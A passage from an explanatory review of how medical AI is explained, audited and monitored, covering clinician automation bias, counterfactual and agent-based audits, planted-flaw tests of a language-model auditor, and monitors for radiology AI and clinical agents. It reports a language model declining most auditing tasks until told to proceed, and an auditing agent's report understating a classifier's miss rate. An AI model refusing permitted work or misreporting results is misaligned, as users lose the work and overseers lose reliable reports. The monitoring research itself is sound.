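| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures show that even very experienced specialists can give the wrong answer more often than not when they think an AI system has suggested it. They don't predict how often radiologists make such mistakes at work, because the radiologists in the study weren't using a real AI system and the researchers had deliberately encouraged them to trust it.

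Doctors who say they distrust AI may be no safer. The University of Toronto's *Making AI more 'explainable' in health-care settings may lead to more mistakes* describes research by Marzyeh Ghassemi in which experts rated advice as less reliable when they thought it came from AI. But the advice influenced their decisions as much as those of novices, who trusted it more.

Ghassemi also cites a study of simple interpretable models by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people who could see a model's formula were less likely to catch its obvious errors than people who saw only its outputs. The result is also a problem for Rudin's position, because it suggests that a readable model can make users less alert.

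Training clinicians in AI may not solve the problem either. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) says clinicians are susceptible to wrong AI advice and cites two studies. In one of them, a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues, the doctors had been trained in AI.

### Advice from language models

Language models give advice in fluent, confident prose, which could make automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that the studies it covers did not test directly.

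*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) comes closest to repeating Jabbour's test with text. Less experienced doctors were more accurate when they had lists of possible diagnoses from language models, but specialists were not. The gains shrank markedly when the models' responses were biased, and adding chain-of-thought reasoning didn't restore them.

Doctors can also ignore good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) discusses an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a later trial, access to GPT-4, now an old model, modestly improved doctors' performance on patient care tasks.

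*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), a randomised trial, reports a similar problem with real patients. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which a language model had raised a red alert, flagging the clinician's notes as incorrect or harmful. The panel rated 918 of the model's outputs as at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Yet clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' decisions justified in only 28.4% of cases. The trial found no evidence that the system improved antibiotic prescribing or the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure.

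An explanation that only made these clinicians more sceptical would therefore have done harm. They needed help to recognise the 42 bad outputs and to follow the good ones more often.

### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

Chen and colleagues also cite a study of routine care in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical record (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*). The study covered 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that belong to Penda Health, a private company. Most clinicians there are clinical officers, who are not doctors but can diagnose and prescribe independently.

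When a clinician pressed a button in the patient's electronic record, the software sent the notes, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o. The fullest replies were several paragraphs about possible diagnoses, gaps in the examination, tests and treatment. The clinician could then change the notes or ignore the advice. Between July and September 2024, staff used the tool in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations.

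The researchers randomly sampled 1,469 consultations in which the clinician had asked for the fullest reply. They recruited 30 Kenyan doctors to compare the notes written before the advice, the advice and the final notes. These reviewers first practised on the same 30 records to check that they scored them similarly. Each consultation then had one reviewer, and a random tenth had a second reviewer who worked independently.

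The reviewers judged 115 of the replies (7.8%) to contain harmful recommendations, most often because they suggested an inappropriate drug or omitted an important possible diagnosis. They rated 78 of these as minor safety concerns and 37 as major. The clinician appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, and did not act on it in the other 48. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result.

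Agweyu and colleagues found that clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the advice that could have made their original plan safer.

That comparison probably exaggerates how persuasive the harmful advice was. When the researchers re-examined the major concerns, most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. A clinician could "adopt" such advice by leaving her notes unchanged, but she had to edit them to adopt helpful advice. Clinicians changed nothing in response to the AI in 62% of the consultations, so inertia may explain some of the gap. The major concerns also depended partly on who reviewed the case, since one reviewer reported 10 of the 37.

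The study had no comparison group without AI, and it didn't test the same advice with and without reasons. Still, more than half of the harmful recommendations ended up in the notes, even though clinicians had several paragraphs of text to assess and were free to reject the advice. Errors may be especially hard to catch when the AI endorses what a clinician already thinks, because the clinician has little reason to look again.

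### When a clinician can check an output

An explanation helps a clinician verify an output if it points her to evidence that she can examine herself and that would look different if the output were wrong. The factory workers' heat maps did this, and a language model can too. Suppose a model advises a nurse to stop giving a heart patient spironolactone because the patient's potassium is 5.9. The nurse can open the laboratory result, see that the potassium is actually 3.9, and reject the advice without knowing how the model works.

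This check covers only the facts the explanation mentions, and a language model may leave out what misled it, as GPT-5.4 often did. If a model gives bad advice because of an old misdiagnosis in the notes but cites only the patient's symptoms, a doctor could confirm every symptom and still be misled.

The clinician also has to understand why the evidence matters. The biased pneumonia model's heat maps showed a serious fault, but in a form that many clinicians apparently couldn't use. Holm suggests adding text that names the feature. This might have helped, because clinicians can question "this prediction is based on signs of old age" much more easily than a coloured patch on a bone.

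Checking an explanation also takes time. Senoner's radiologists spent about 10 seconds on each X-ray whether or not they had a heat map. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its outputs become harder to verify. A long explanation could therefore make a doctor more likely to accept an output if she doesn't have time to read and check the explanation.

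An explanation may only reassure a clinician who can't check the evidence. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which explanations with no real information produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones. A hospital would therefore have to test whether explanations work, rather than ask its staff if they find them helpful. The test would mix wrong outputs with correct ones and compare how many of each the staff accept with and without the explanations.

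## What an AI auditor can find by querying a model

An AI auditor can spend hours testing a model before anyone uses it, whereas a clinician may have only seconds to judge an output. The auditor can vary the inputs thousands of times and record how the outputs change. Researchers have tried this on models that analyze images and on models that use tables of patient data.

### Changing an image until the verdict changes

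An auditor can change a patient's age in a table and leave everything else alone, but an image has no separate entry for each feature. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues got around this with generative models, networks that produce realistic images. They audited five classifiers meant to distinguish melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from harmless growths that look like it. Two were smartphone apps that anyone could download, and a later version of a third had approval for use in Europe.

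For each classifier, the researchers trained a generator to redraw a picture of a skin lesion so that the classifier's output moved to a chosen level. The redrawn picture had to look real and stay close enough to the original for the generator to turn it back. This produced pairs of pictures of the same lesion, one classified as benign and the other as malignant. An earlier version of the method also made changes that had no effect on the classifier's output. The researchers altered the training to prevent this, so any difference within a pair should have affected the output.

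Two dermatologists still had to put the differences into words. They compared the pictures in each pair side by side, without knowing which one the classifier had labeled malignant. Each of 192 pictures was redrawn for all five classifiers, making 960 pairs. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so each dermatologist must have spent about 24 hours comparing them, on top of the time both spent rejecting badly drawn pictures.

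All five classifiers relied partly on signs that dermatologists use, above all dark pigment in the lesion. They also responded to the surrounding skin, including its texture, hair and pinkness. Pinker pictures shifted one classifier's output towards benign and another's towards malignant. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), Alex DeGrave says that the pinkness could come from an image's lighting or colour balance, so a patient's result might depend on the room's lighting.

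Hair usually made a benign verdict more likely in pictures taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, but it could make a malignant verdict more likely in ordinary photographs. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a classifier's training set may have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That could explain only the pattern in ordinary photographs.

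The researchers checked the finding about pinkness by shifting the colour of 20,260 real images and rerunning the classifiers. The outputs moved in the directions the generated pairs had suggested, by up to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the strongest evidence in the study because only the colour changed. The researchers had no reliable way to add hair or remove a pigment pattern without altering something else, so the findings about those features depend on what the dermatologists saw in generated images.

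The method also can't distinguish between causes that look alike in an image. The "malignant" pictures often had darker skin around the lesion, especially for a classifier whose training images showed only light skin. The difference could reflect skin tone, in which case the classifier may raise more false alarms for people with dark skin, or it could reflect shadow or camera exposure. DeGrave and colleagues couldn't tell which.

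A saliency map would probably have missed most of this, because it shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output, and a colour cast affects the whole image. But the audit needed more than queries, because the researchers trained each generator together with a copy of the classifier, which required the classifier's parameters. For the two apps, they extracted these parameters from the installation files. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) notes that other developers declined to share their full models, so nobody could audit those models this way.

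Image generators have improved since. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* reports that eye specialists could hardly distinguish generated retinal images from real ones, and *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* applies the approach to slides of tumour tissue. Better images make the comparison more trustworthy, but the differences still have to be identified. Google's version of the method, described in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024), also relies on a panel of experts to interpret the images.

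### An agent that chooses the tests

*An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes ModelAuditor, a system that gives more of the work to a language model. The user supplies an image classifier and some labelled images, and describes the classifier's intended setting. Two instances of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, then debate which measures of accuracy matter and which of 22 kinds of image alteration, such as dimmer light, blur or a zoomed-out view, are likely in practice. Ordinary software applies the chosen alterations to a sample of the images and measures the classifier's accuracy after each one. The language model then writes a report and answers questions about it. An audit took less than ten minutes and cost under 50 cents.

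Kuhn and Buettner tested an AI auditing agent on a melanoma classifier from a 2020 competition and told it that rural clinics would use the classifier with smartphone cameras. The agent found that modest changes in brightness reduced the classifier's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. The classifier also did worse when the lesion was small in the frame, and it was overconfident.

The agent's report wrongly concluded that under typical clinic lighting the classifier "would miss every third melanoma". A sensitivity of 0.47 means that it misses 53% of melanomas, up from 41% before anyone changed the brightness. The figure doesn't fit the extra misses either, which came to 12 in every 100 melanomas, or a fifth of those it had caught before. Kuhn and Buettner repeat the one-in-three figure in their own text. The measurements may be sound, but a clinic manager would probably read the report's conclusion,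 which greatly understates the danger.

The researchers then ran the classifier on photographs from other sources, and its AUROC fell by more than 15%. They take this as confirming the weaknesses the agent had identified. But these photographs differed from the training images in lighting, framing and background, so the drop doesn't show which difference caused it.

The agent also recommends alterations to apply to the training images, so that a retrained model learns to handle them. According to the study's summary, this recovered 15% to 25% of the performance that models lost in new settings, but the detailed results don't match that figure. The table shows balanced accuracy for four networks that look for cancer in slides of lymph nodes. Its last two columns show accuracy at the new hospital after retraining with either a generic set of alterations called AutoAugment or the ones ModelAuditor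 recommended.

| Network | Hospitals in the training data | New hospital | New hospital, AutoAugment | New hospital, ModelAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.9% | 87.1% | 91.8% | 95.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 99.0% | 88.5% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| VGG-19 | 98.9% | 95.2% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Vision transformer | 98.3% | 73.8% | 86.4% | 88.4% |

On these figures, ModelAuditor's advice recovered 29% to 70% of the lost accuracy, more than is stated in the summary. But AutoAugment, which isn't tailored to the hospital, recovered 28% to 52%, so a large part of the benefit came from altering the training images in any way.

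On chest X-rays, ModelAuditor's advantage over AutoAugment was at most 0.7 points of AUROC. The advantage was clearer on skin lesions, where AutoAugment made three of the four networks worse at a new clinic and ModelAuditor improved all four, though one only slightly. The study didn't compare the agent's advice with that of a pathologist, who would know that laboratories stain their slides differently.

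Nobody had a full list of these classifiers' faults, so the study can't show how many of them ModelAuditor missed.

### Twenty-four planted flaws

Researchers can count the flaws an auditor misses if they plant the flaws themselves. Liu and Yang did this with the stroke models whose accuracy they had compared. They made three copies of each of the eight clean models and planted one flaw in each copy, which gave them 32 models, 24 of them flawed.

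| Planted flaw | Example | Audits by GPT-6 Astra that found it | Models in which a script found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk too low for a group of patients | Women who have lost half their field of vision | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| A known danger sign lowers the risk | Drowsiness | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Risk jumps at an arbitrary cut-off | Systolic blood pressure above 159 | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |

The flaws were large. The first and third kinds moved the log-odds by 1.0, enough to change a 50% risk to 27% or 73%.

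The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could write short programs that submitted invented patients to a model and received the predicted log-odds, but it couldn't see the model's parameters, any patient's record or any outcome. It audited each model three times without knowing which ones had flaws. A typical audit took 16 minutes and 12 programs. Liu and Yang decided in advance how to judge the results, and they checked afterwards that Astra hadn't tried to look inside the models.

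Queries can expose the first kind of flaw. Suppose a model gives a man log-odds of −1.0, which rise to −0.4 if he has also lost half his field of vision. It gives a similar woman without vision loss −0.9, so with the same loss she should get about −0.3. If she gets −1.3 instead, the model has put her log-odds 1.0 lower than her other characteristics imply. The arithmetic is easy, but the auditor first has to think of testing sex and vision together.

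Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 96%. All three misses were on one logistic regression, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a disorder of spatial perception. That reversal was the smallest. Astra audited each model three times and either found the flaw every time or missed it every time, so the result amounts to 24 tests instead of 72, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 80% to 99%. In 68 of the 69 successful audits, the planted flaw was the first problem on Astra's list.

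Liu and Yang wrote a script to look for the flaws, and it found all 24. They wrote it knowing which three kinds of flaw to look for, and they gave it a list of established risk factors for stroke patients. Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of flaw, but it had to design its own search and use its own medical knowledge. A script seems the better choice for flaws that a hospital already knows how to describe, because it is cheap and gives the same answer every time.

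### Why most reported problems failed the check

Astra also reported many problems that nobody had planted. A program could check 1,089 of its reports against the models, and 655 (60%) failed the check. Liu and Yang had expected about 10% to fail.

The main reason was that the check considered only average effects of at least 0.25 in log-odds, enough to raise a 50% risk to 56%, and many of Astra's reports described smaller effects. Boosted trees and explainable boosting machines are built from yes-or-no flowcharts, so their predictions change in small steps. Astra listed about 20 problems per audit for these models, compared with 1.5 for logistic regressions. If a model's log-odds rise by 0.1 at age 71, Astra is right that the step exists, but correcting it would barely change anyone's care.

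| Result of checking the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| In the model, but smaller than the check required | 412 | 38% |
| True only for some patients | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Liu and Yang chose the three categories of failure after seeing the results, so the breakdown is more tentative than the overall 60%.

The reports' reliability depended heavily on the type of claim. Only 9% of the reported steps were missing from the model. Astra also claimed that some risk factors worked in the wrong direction. The program could check 113 of these claims and found no trace of 62 (55%). Only 22 passed, and at least 21 of those were the planted reversals. These claims are also the most likely to alarm a doctor, since a model that treats a danger sign as protective could lead to the wrong patients being sent home.

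The order of Astra's list is less useful than it first seems. Of the 24 audits of clean models, 21 reported at least one problem. The first problem on the list passed the check in only 6 of them, and in 11 it wasn't in the model at all. A hospital that receives a list doesn't know whether the model has a serious flaw, so it can't assume the first item is real.

But anyone who can query the model can also test the claims without data on patient outcomes. Liu and Yang suggest having the language model propose problems and a program check each one before a person reads it. The hospital would have to choose the threshold carefully, because the check in this study would have removed most of the trivial steps but also the 79 reports that were true only for some patients. Those reports could matter when the hospital treats similar patients.

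### A description with 128 terms

In each audit, Astra also wrote a surrogate, a formula that approximates the audited model's log-odds. Liu and Yang measured its faithfulness with R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, where 1 is a perfect match. Astra's surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a surrogate that an analyst fitted by a standard method.

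Neural networks were the hardest to imitate, with a mean R² of 0.941. For these, the surrogate's log-odds were off by an average of 0.27. At a true output of 50%, an error of that size would produce an estimate of 43% or 57%.

Astra's formulas had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 in the analyst's. About 25 of the 128 multiplied two inputs together. Others applied only above a cut-off, such as the number of years a patient is over 70. One input can therefore appear in many terms, some of which may raise the risk while others lower it. To see how age affects a patient's prediction, a doctor would have to find every term that contains age and add them up, so it would be quicker to rerun the model with a different age.

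The surrogate explains very little to a clinician, and Liu and Yang don't claim that it can be read at a glance. Its advantage over a prose explanation is that a program can compare it with the model and show where the two differ. But a high R² mainly reflects how well the surrogate matches the model on common kinds of patient, so a surrogate could score 0.98 and still be badly wrong about a group that makes up 1% of the ward.

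Half of the audited models were also logistic regressions or explainable boosting machines, which people can read without a surrogate.

### Surprising patterns and later patients

A model might have learned something true that doctors don't know, so Liu and Yang asked Astra to list every relationship it found medically surprising. Astra listed 601 across the eight clean models. The researchers then tested each relationship on patients who joined the stroke trial after those in the training data.

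Only 68 of the 601 relationships (11%) held in the later patients. Randomly chosen pairs of inputs, each given a random direction, held 6% of the time. A conventional statistical search of the training data produced 101 candidates, of which 28% held. After the researchers discarded candidates that weren't clearly present in the training data, 33% of Astra's remaining candidates held, compared with 30% of the search's. When each relationship was counted once per outcome, 19 of Astra's passed both tests, and the search had also found 16 of those.

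The rate could be low even if Astra read the models correctly, because a flexible model learns accidental patterns from its training data along with real ones, and an accurate description includes both. Astra also estimated how likely each relationship was to hold, but its estimates were only weakly predictive, with a C statistic of 0.66.

Even a relationship that holds in later patients can be unsafe to act on. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data would probably have held in later patients, as long as hospitals kept sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care.

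### Queries compared with access to the weights

Companies often refuse to disclose a model's weights, the numbers a network multiplies its inputs by. If an audit needed the weights, hospitals could audit only the models whose owners agreed to share them. When Liu and Yang gave Astra the weights of two of the stroke networks, its surrogates had a mean R² of 0.951, compared with 0.947 when it could only query the same networks.

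Two networks are too few to settle the question, but a companion study with simulated patients supports the result. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks to predict death after a bleed around the brain. Some had learned one planted relationship, such as a risk that starts to rise when a blood result exceeds 6, and others had learned none.

| What Astra had | Weights in the network | Planted relationship recovered | False alarms where there was none |
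|---|---|---|---|
| The weights as text, no calculator | 353 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 3 |
| The weights as text, no calculator | 1,217 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| The weights as text, no calculator | 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| The weights and a calculator | 353 to 38,401 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 15 |
| Predictions only and a calculator | 3,457 or 38,401 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 6 |

Without a calculator, Astra couldn't do enough arithmetic to follow the larger networks. It worked out how the output changed around one typical patient and assumed the same held for everyone. With a calculator, it could try many patients, and then having the weights made no measurable difference.

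Very different weights can produce the same outputs, and only the outputs affect patients. Researchers rearranged two small networks so that every weight changed but no output did, and Astra still found the same relationships at the same strength.

The result assumes the auditor can make unlimited queries. Liu and Yang mention Nusrat and Nusrat's study of radiotherapy planning, in which a language model with no tools and a limited number of queries did worse than one that read the weights. A company could therefore offer query access and still prevent a proper audit by allowing only a few queries a day.

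The companion study also tested whether Astra could detect biased records. The researchers lowered the recorded risk of death for women over 65 who worked as farmers, to imitate deaths that go unrecorded when families take dying patients home. With a calculator, Astra identified this group in all six audits, three of which used predictions alone. Its estimate of the age limit was almost exact. It raised one false alarm in six audits of a network trained on correct records. A script found the group in under a second but put the age limit at 70.

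Queries can show that a model treats a group unusually, but not why. If women farmers really did survive more often, a network trained on correct records could make the same predictions. Somebody who knows how the hospital records deaths has to decide whether the difference is real or a recording error. Such an error would be harder to spot if it affected all farmers equally, because no subgroup would stand out and farming would look like a protective factor.

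Astra's willingness to do an audit also depended on how its instructions were worded. When the instructions were a single sentence and Astra had no calculator, it declined 17 of 21 tasks that involved auditing or repairing a network. It argued, for example, that nobody can say whether a group's risk is too low without defining what it should be. The objection is reasonable, but a hospital would have received no audit. After Liu and Yang added a paragraph telling Astra to choose a sensible definition and continue, it stopped declining.

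Repairing a network requires its weights, and Astra was worst at this. The researchers asked it to raise the log-odds of the older women farmers by exactly 1.6 and leave everyone else's unchanged. In three attempts without a calculator, it raised every patient's log-odds by 0.8. This minimizes the largest error for any one patient, but it makes the predictions wrong for the 96% of patients who needed no correction. With a calculator and a stated tolerance, it came much closer, though a simple script still did slightly better.

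### Flaws that nobody announced

Liu and Yang's two studies are preprints that tested mainly one company's models. The stroke study used a single dataset that has been public for years, so Astra may have been exposed to the trial's published results. That could have helped it predict which relationships were real, but wouldn't have revealed where the researchers had planted a flaw.

A more serious limit is that Astra's instructions described the three kinds of problem to look for, and the planted flaws were large and matched those descriptions. Auditors of real systems don't know in advance which faults they will find. Nobody had listed deformed bones as a risk for the hip-fracture network before a radiologist studied its errors, and nobody expected one department's X-rays to have inverted colours. A language model would have the greatest advantage over a script in finding such unexpected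 faults, but Liu and Yang acknowledge that their study doesn't show what a model finds when it isn't told what kind of flaw to expect.

The results may not carry over to images either. A program can test every pair of a stroke model's 25 inputs, but even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 150,000 values. DeGrave and colleagues needed the classifiers' parameters, weeks of computing and two dermatologists to find changes worth describing. Kuhn and Buettner avoided most of that work by giving their agent a fixed catalogue of alterations. The catalogue includes darkening and blurring an image, but not removing hair from the skin or a drain from the chest, so the agent would never have tested for either shortcut.

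## What AI monitors catch while a system is in use

A monitor has to assess a model's output, usually before anyone knows the right answer, whereas an auditor can test the model on patients whose outcomes are already known. If a detector labels a head scan clear, the first proof that it missed a bleed may be another scan two days later. Because a monitor can't measure whether an output is correct, it has to look for signs that tend to accompany errors.

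An AI monitor can flag unusual inputs, such as an X-ray of a patient lying at an odd angle, and scans that other models read differently. It can also check whether a series of actions breaks a rule, for example if an agent raises a dose twice without a blood test in between. All of these checks can mislead, since a model may read an odd X-ray correctly and several models may agree on a wrong answer.

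### Watching inputs and outputs

FAMOS is a monitoring service that runs inside each hospital's own network and sends only summary figures to a central dashboard. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested it in a simulation at two large NHS trusts. Two commercial AI products read 898 old chest X-rays at one trust and 564 at the other while FAMOS tracked the products. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes FAMOS.

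FAMOS finds unusual inputs by using a neural network to turn each X-ray into a list of numbers, then measuring how far that list is from the average. It flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays at the first trust. Luis and colleagues report that 90% of these had real problems, most often a badly positioned patient. A hospital could use such flags to improve its images. But the number of flags means little, because the researchers set the threshold so that slightly under a tenth of the X-rays would exceed it, however good the images were. They also didn't compare the products' outputs with correct diagnoses, so it's unknown whether the products made more mistakes on the flagged X-rays.

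FAMOS also keeps a running total to check whether a product has started to report a finding more or less often than expected for patients of the same age and sex. Suppose a product normally reports a finding in 10% of such patients, and the hospital wants to know if the odds have doubled, which would raise the rate to about 18%. Each positive output adds 0.60 to the total, the natural logarithm of the raised rate divided by the normal rate, and each negative output subtracts 0.10. At the normal rate, the subtractions outweigh the additions and the total falls. If the rate has risen to 18%, the total climbs until it crosses an alarm limit.

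Four findings set off alarms at the first trust, three for one product and one for the other. Some or all of these may have been false alarms. Each chart had about a 5% chance of producing one, and the researchers ran separate charts for every finding, in both directions, for both products. Forty such charts would produce two false alarms on average. A genuine alarm would show that something had changed, but wouldn't identify which outputs were wrong.

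The service also recorded whether four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the AI's outputs on 180 X-rays, spread over ten sessions in three months. At one trust, agreement stayed at around 72%. At the other, it rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, according to the study's statistical model, though no single reader changed enough to cross an alarm limit. The rise could reflect automation bias, or the readers may have learned when the AI was reliable. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which without the correct diagnoses.

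During the trial run, the software kept its raw data for only 30 days. The researchers collected the second trust's data too late, so they could report the input and output checks for only one trust. A hospital investigating an injury months later would need that raw data.

A simulation can't show whether monitoring protects patients. Luis and colleagues mention that the Mayo Clinic, Stanford and the diagnostics company Unilabs already monitor radiology AI in routine work. The Mayo Clinic tracks how often staff use each product, how it fails, whether its data drift and what users think of it. This experience shows that monitoring is practical. To show a benefit, researchers would also have to count the errors that a monitor stopped, or compare patients treated with and without monitoring.

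### Five networks that check a detector

Stanford's Ensembled Monitoring Model assesses each scan individually. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) used it to monitor a commercial, FDA-cleared detector of bleeding inside the skull. The detector is a black box that returns a yes or no and marks suspicious slices.

The researchers trained five convolutional networks of different designs to answer the same question as the detector, using 18,370 head CT scans from a public competition. The detector and the five networks each read every new scan separately. The monitor counts how many of the five gave the same answer as the detector and converts the count into a level of confidence.

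| Networks that agree with the detector | Confidence if the detector reports a bleed | Confidence if it reports none |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Increased | Increased |
| 3 or 4 | Similar | Similar |
| 1 or 2 | Decreased | Similar |
| 0 | Decreased | Decreased |

"Similar" means the radiologist should trust the output about as much as usual. If confidence is decreased, the radiologist should set the output aside and examine the scan as they normally would. None of this requires access to the detector's parameters, so a hospital could do it without the seller's help.

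Fang and colleagues tested the monitor on 2,919 scans from Stanford, 1,315 of which showed a haemorrhage. In 1,479 scans (51%), the detector was right and all five networks agreed with it. Most of these showed an obvious bleed or a clearly normal brain.

Haemorrhages are less common in ordinary practice than in the test set, so the researchers resampled the scans to simulate prevalences of 30%, 15% and 5%. They assumed that radiologists would correct every error among the scans with decreased confidence. A false alarm is a correct output that the monitor marked for review.

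| Prevalence | Detector reports a bleed: relative gain in accuracy | False alarms | Detector reports none: relative gain in accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The 38% is a relative gain. At 5% prevalence, on the study's counts, about 46% of the haemorrhages the detector reports are real, and the gain raises that to about 63%, an increase of about 17 percentage points. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* describes the version that *npj Digital Medicine* published in October 2025. Its main figures match those in the preprint, but it presents the 38% as a gain on images that contain a haemorrhage. The gain applies to scans that the detector labelled as haemorrhages, and at this prevalence more than half of those contain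 none.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the monitor is worthwhile whenever the detector reports a bleed, but that when it reports none, the benefit outweighs the false alarms only at 30% prevalence. They compare the percentage gain in accuracy with the percentage of false alarms, but the gain is relative to the detector's accuracy on that kind of output, while the false alarms appear to be a share of all scans. In 1,000 scans at 5% prevalence, monitoring the "no bleed" outputs would lead to about 14 unnecessary reviews and find about 4 missed bleeds. Many hospitals would willingly review 18 scans again to find four bleeds.

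### The errors that all five networks shared

The monitor's more serious weakness is the number of errors it misses. The detector was wrong in 592 scans, and in 138 of those (23%) all five networks agreed with it, so the monitor didn't mark the error. Fang and colleagues report a failure rate of 4%, which Stanford Medicine repeats, but that counts the missed errors as a share of all scans rather than of the detector's errors.

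The detector and all five networks missed a haemorrhage in 117 of the 138 shared failures and reported one that wasn't there in the other 21. (The preprint lists the 21 as "positive" and the 117 as "negative". These must be the detector's answers, because otherwise the counts don't add up to the 1,315 scans with a haemorrhage and 1,604 without.) Most of the missed haemorrhages were presumably very faint, since nearly all the shared failures involved either extremely subtle haemorrhages or features that closely resemble one.

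By the same counts, the detector missed 532 of the 1,315 haemorrhages (40%). The reported gains can be used to estimate how the monitor rated those misses.

| Monitor's confidence in the detector's "no bleed" | Missed haemorrhages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 117 | 22% |
| Similar | about 315 | 59% |
| Decreased | about 100 | 19% |

The monitor would therefore have sent radiologists back to about a fifth of the missed haemorrhages, but for slightly more than a fifth it would have signalled greater confidence in the detector's wrong result. Hospitals could catch more missed haemorrhages by also reviewing scans on which only one or two networks agreed with the detector, but this would also produce more false alarms.

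The five networks were trained separately, but their errors weren't independent. All five missed 22% of the haemorrhages that the detector missed. If each had missed 40% of haemorrhages, as the detector did, and their errors had been unrelated, that figure would have been about 1%. Faint bleeds are hard for every network to detect. The commercial detector may also have been trained on the same public scans as the monitor, but its maker doesn't disclose the training data.

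Full agreement is still informative on average. At 15% prevalence, about 7% of the detector's "no bleed" outputs are wrong, compared with about 3% of those that all five networks support. But agreement is least reassuring for small bleeds, where radiologists most need help. Fang and colleagues analysed 281 scans in more detail. Among those with a haemorrhage, the size of the bleed was the main influence on agreement, which was higher for larger bleeds.

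No radiologist used the monitor in this test. The assumption that radiologists would correct every marked error is optimistic, because experienced doctors often accept wrong advice. They might also read a scan less carefully after seeing "increased confidence". Fang and colleagues themselves warn that unanimous wrong answers could lead to more misdiagnoses.

### Rules about the order of events

An AI agent that adjusts a patient's heart-failure drugs over months can make mistakes that no single output reveals. For example, raising a dose on Monday and again on Thursday may seem reasonable each time, but the second increase may be dangerous if nobody has measured the patient's potassium since the first. A monitor can detect this mistake without knowing the right dose, by checking the record for a potassium test between the two increases.

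Language models are poor at finding such breaches in long records. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, found that the models became less accurate as the relevant events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew. They propose using a language model only to label individual events and a conventional program to check the order of those events against a rule. The rule is written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen next, always, eventually or until something else happens. With this method, small language models did as well as or better than leading models that judged the whole record themselves.

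For the heart patient, the rule could be

always (dose increase → next (no dose increase until potassium result))

The program would report a breach as soon as a second increase appeared without a test result in between. If the hospital's rule instead said only that a potassium test must eventually follow every increase, the program could never report a breach, because the test might still happen later.

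Alamdari and colleagues take their examples from fields such as finance and customer service, where an invoice or a payment is easy to recognise. Patients and clinical agents phrase things less predictably, so the language model might not recognise "take two of the white tablets from now on" as a dose increase.

### Harmful decisions before a correct diagnosis

Rules cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. Chen and colleagues tested how often AI systems make harmful decisions of any kind by replaying 300 cases to them in stages. The cases were 96 admissions to the cardiology department of a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from a US hospital and 108 teaching cases from several specialties. At each stage, each system was given only the results available by then and its own earlier decisions. It then proposed tests and treatment and recommended whether the patient should stay in hospital.

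The researchers had good reason to hold back later results. When they gave systems the complete record and asked what the systems would have done on an earlier day, about half of the decisions explicitly relied on results that didn't exist on that day.

Annotators with clinical backgrounds rated a sample of 300 trajectories, each a series of decisions by one system about one case. Three people scored every decision, and senior physicians settled large disagreements. A decision counted as potentially harmful if following it could credibly have caused moderate or severe harm, whether through what it included or what it left out. The table covers only trajectories that ended in an acceptable diagnosis.

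| Cases | At least one potentially harmful decision | 95% confidence interval | At least one clinically unacceptable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% | 42.9% to 66.9% | 24.8% |
| US hospital | 76.2% | 59.5% to 87.5% | 51.0% |
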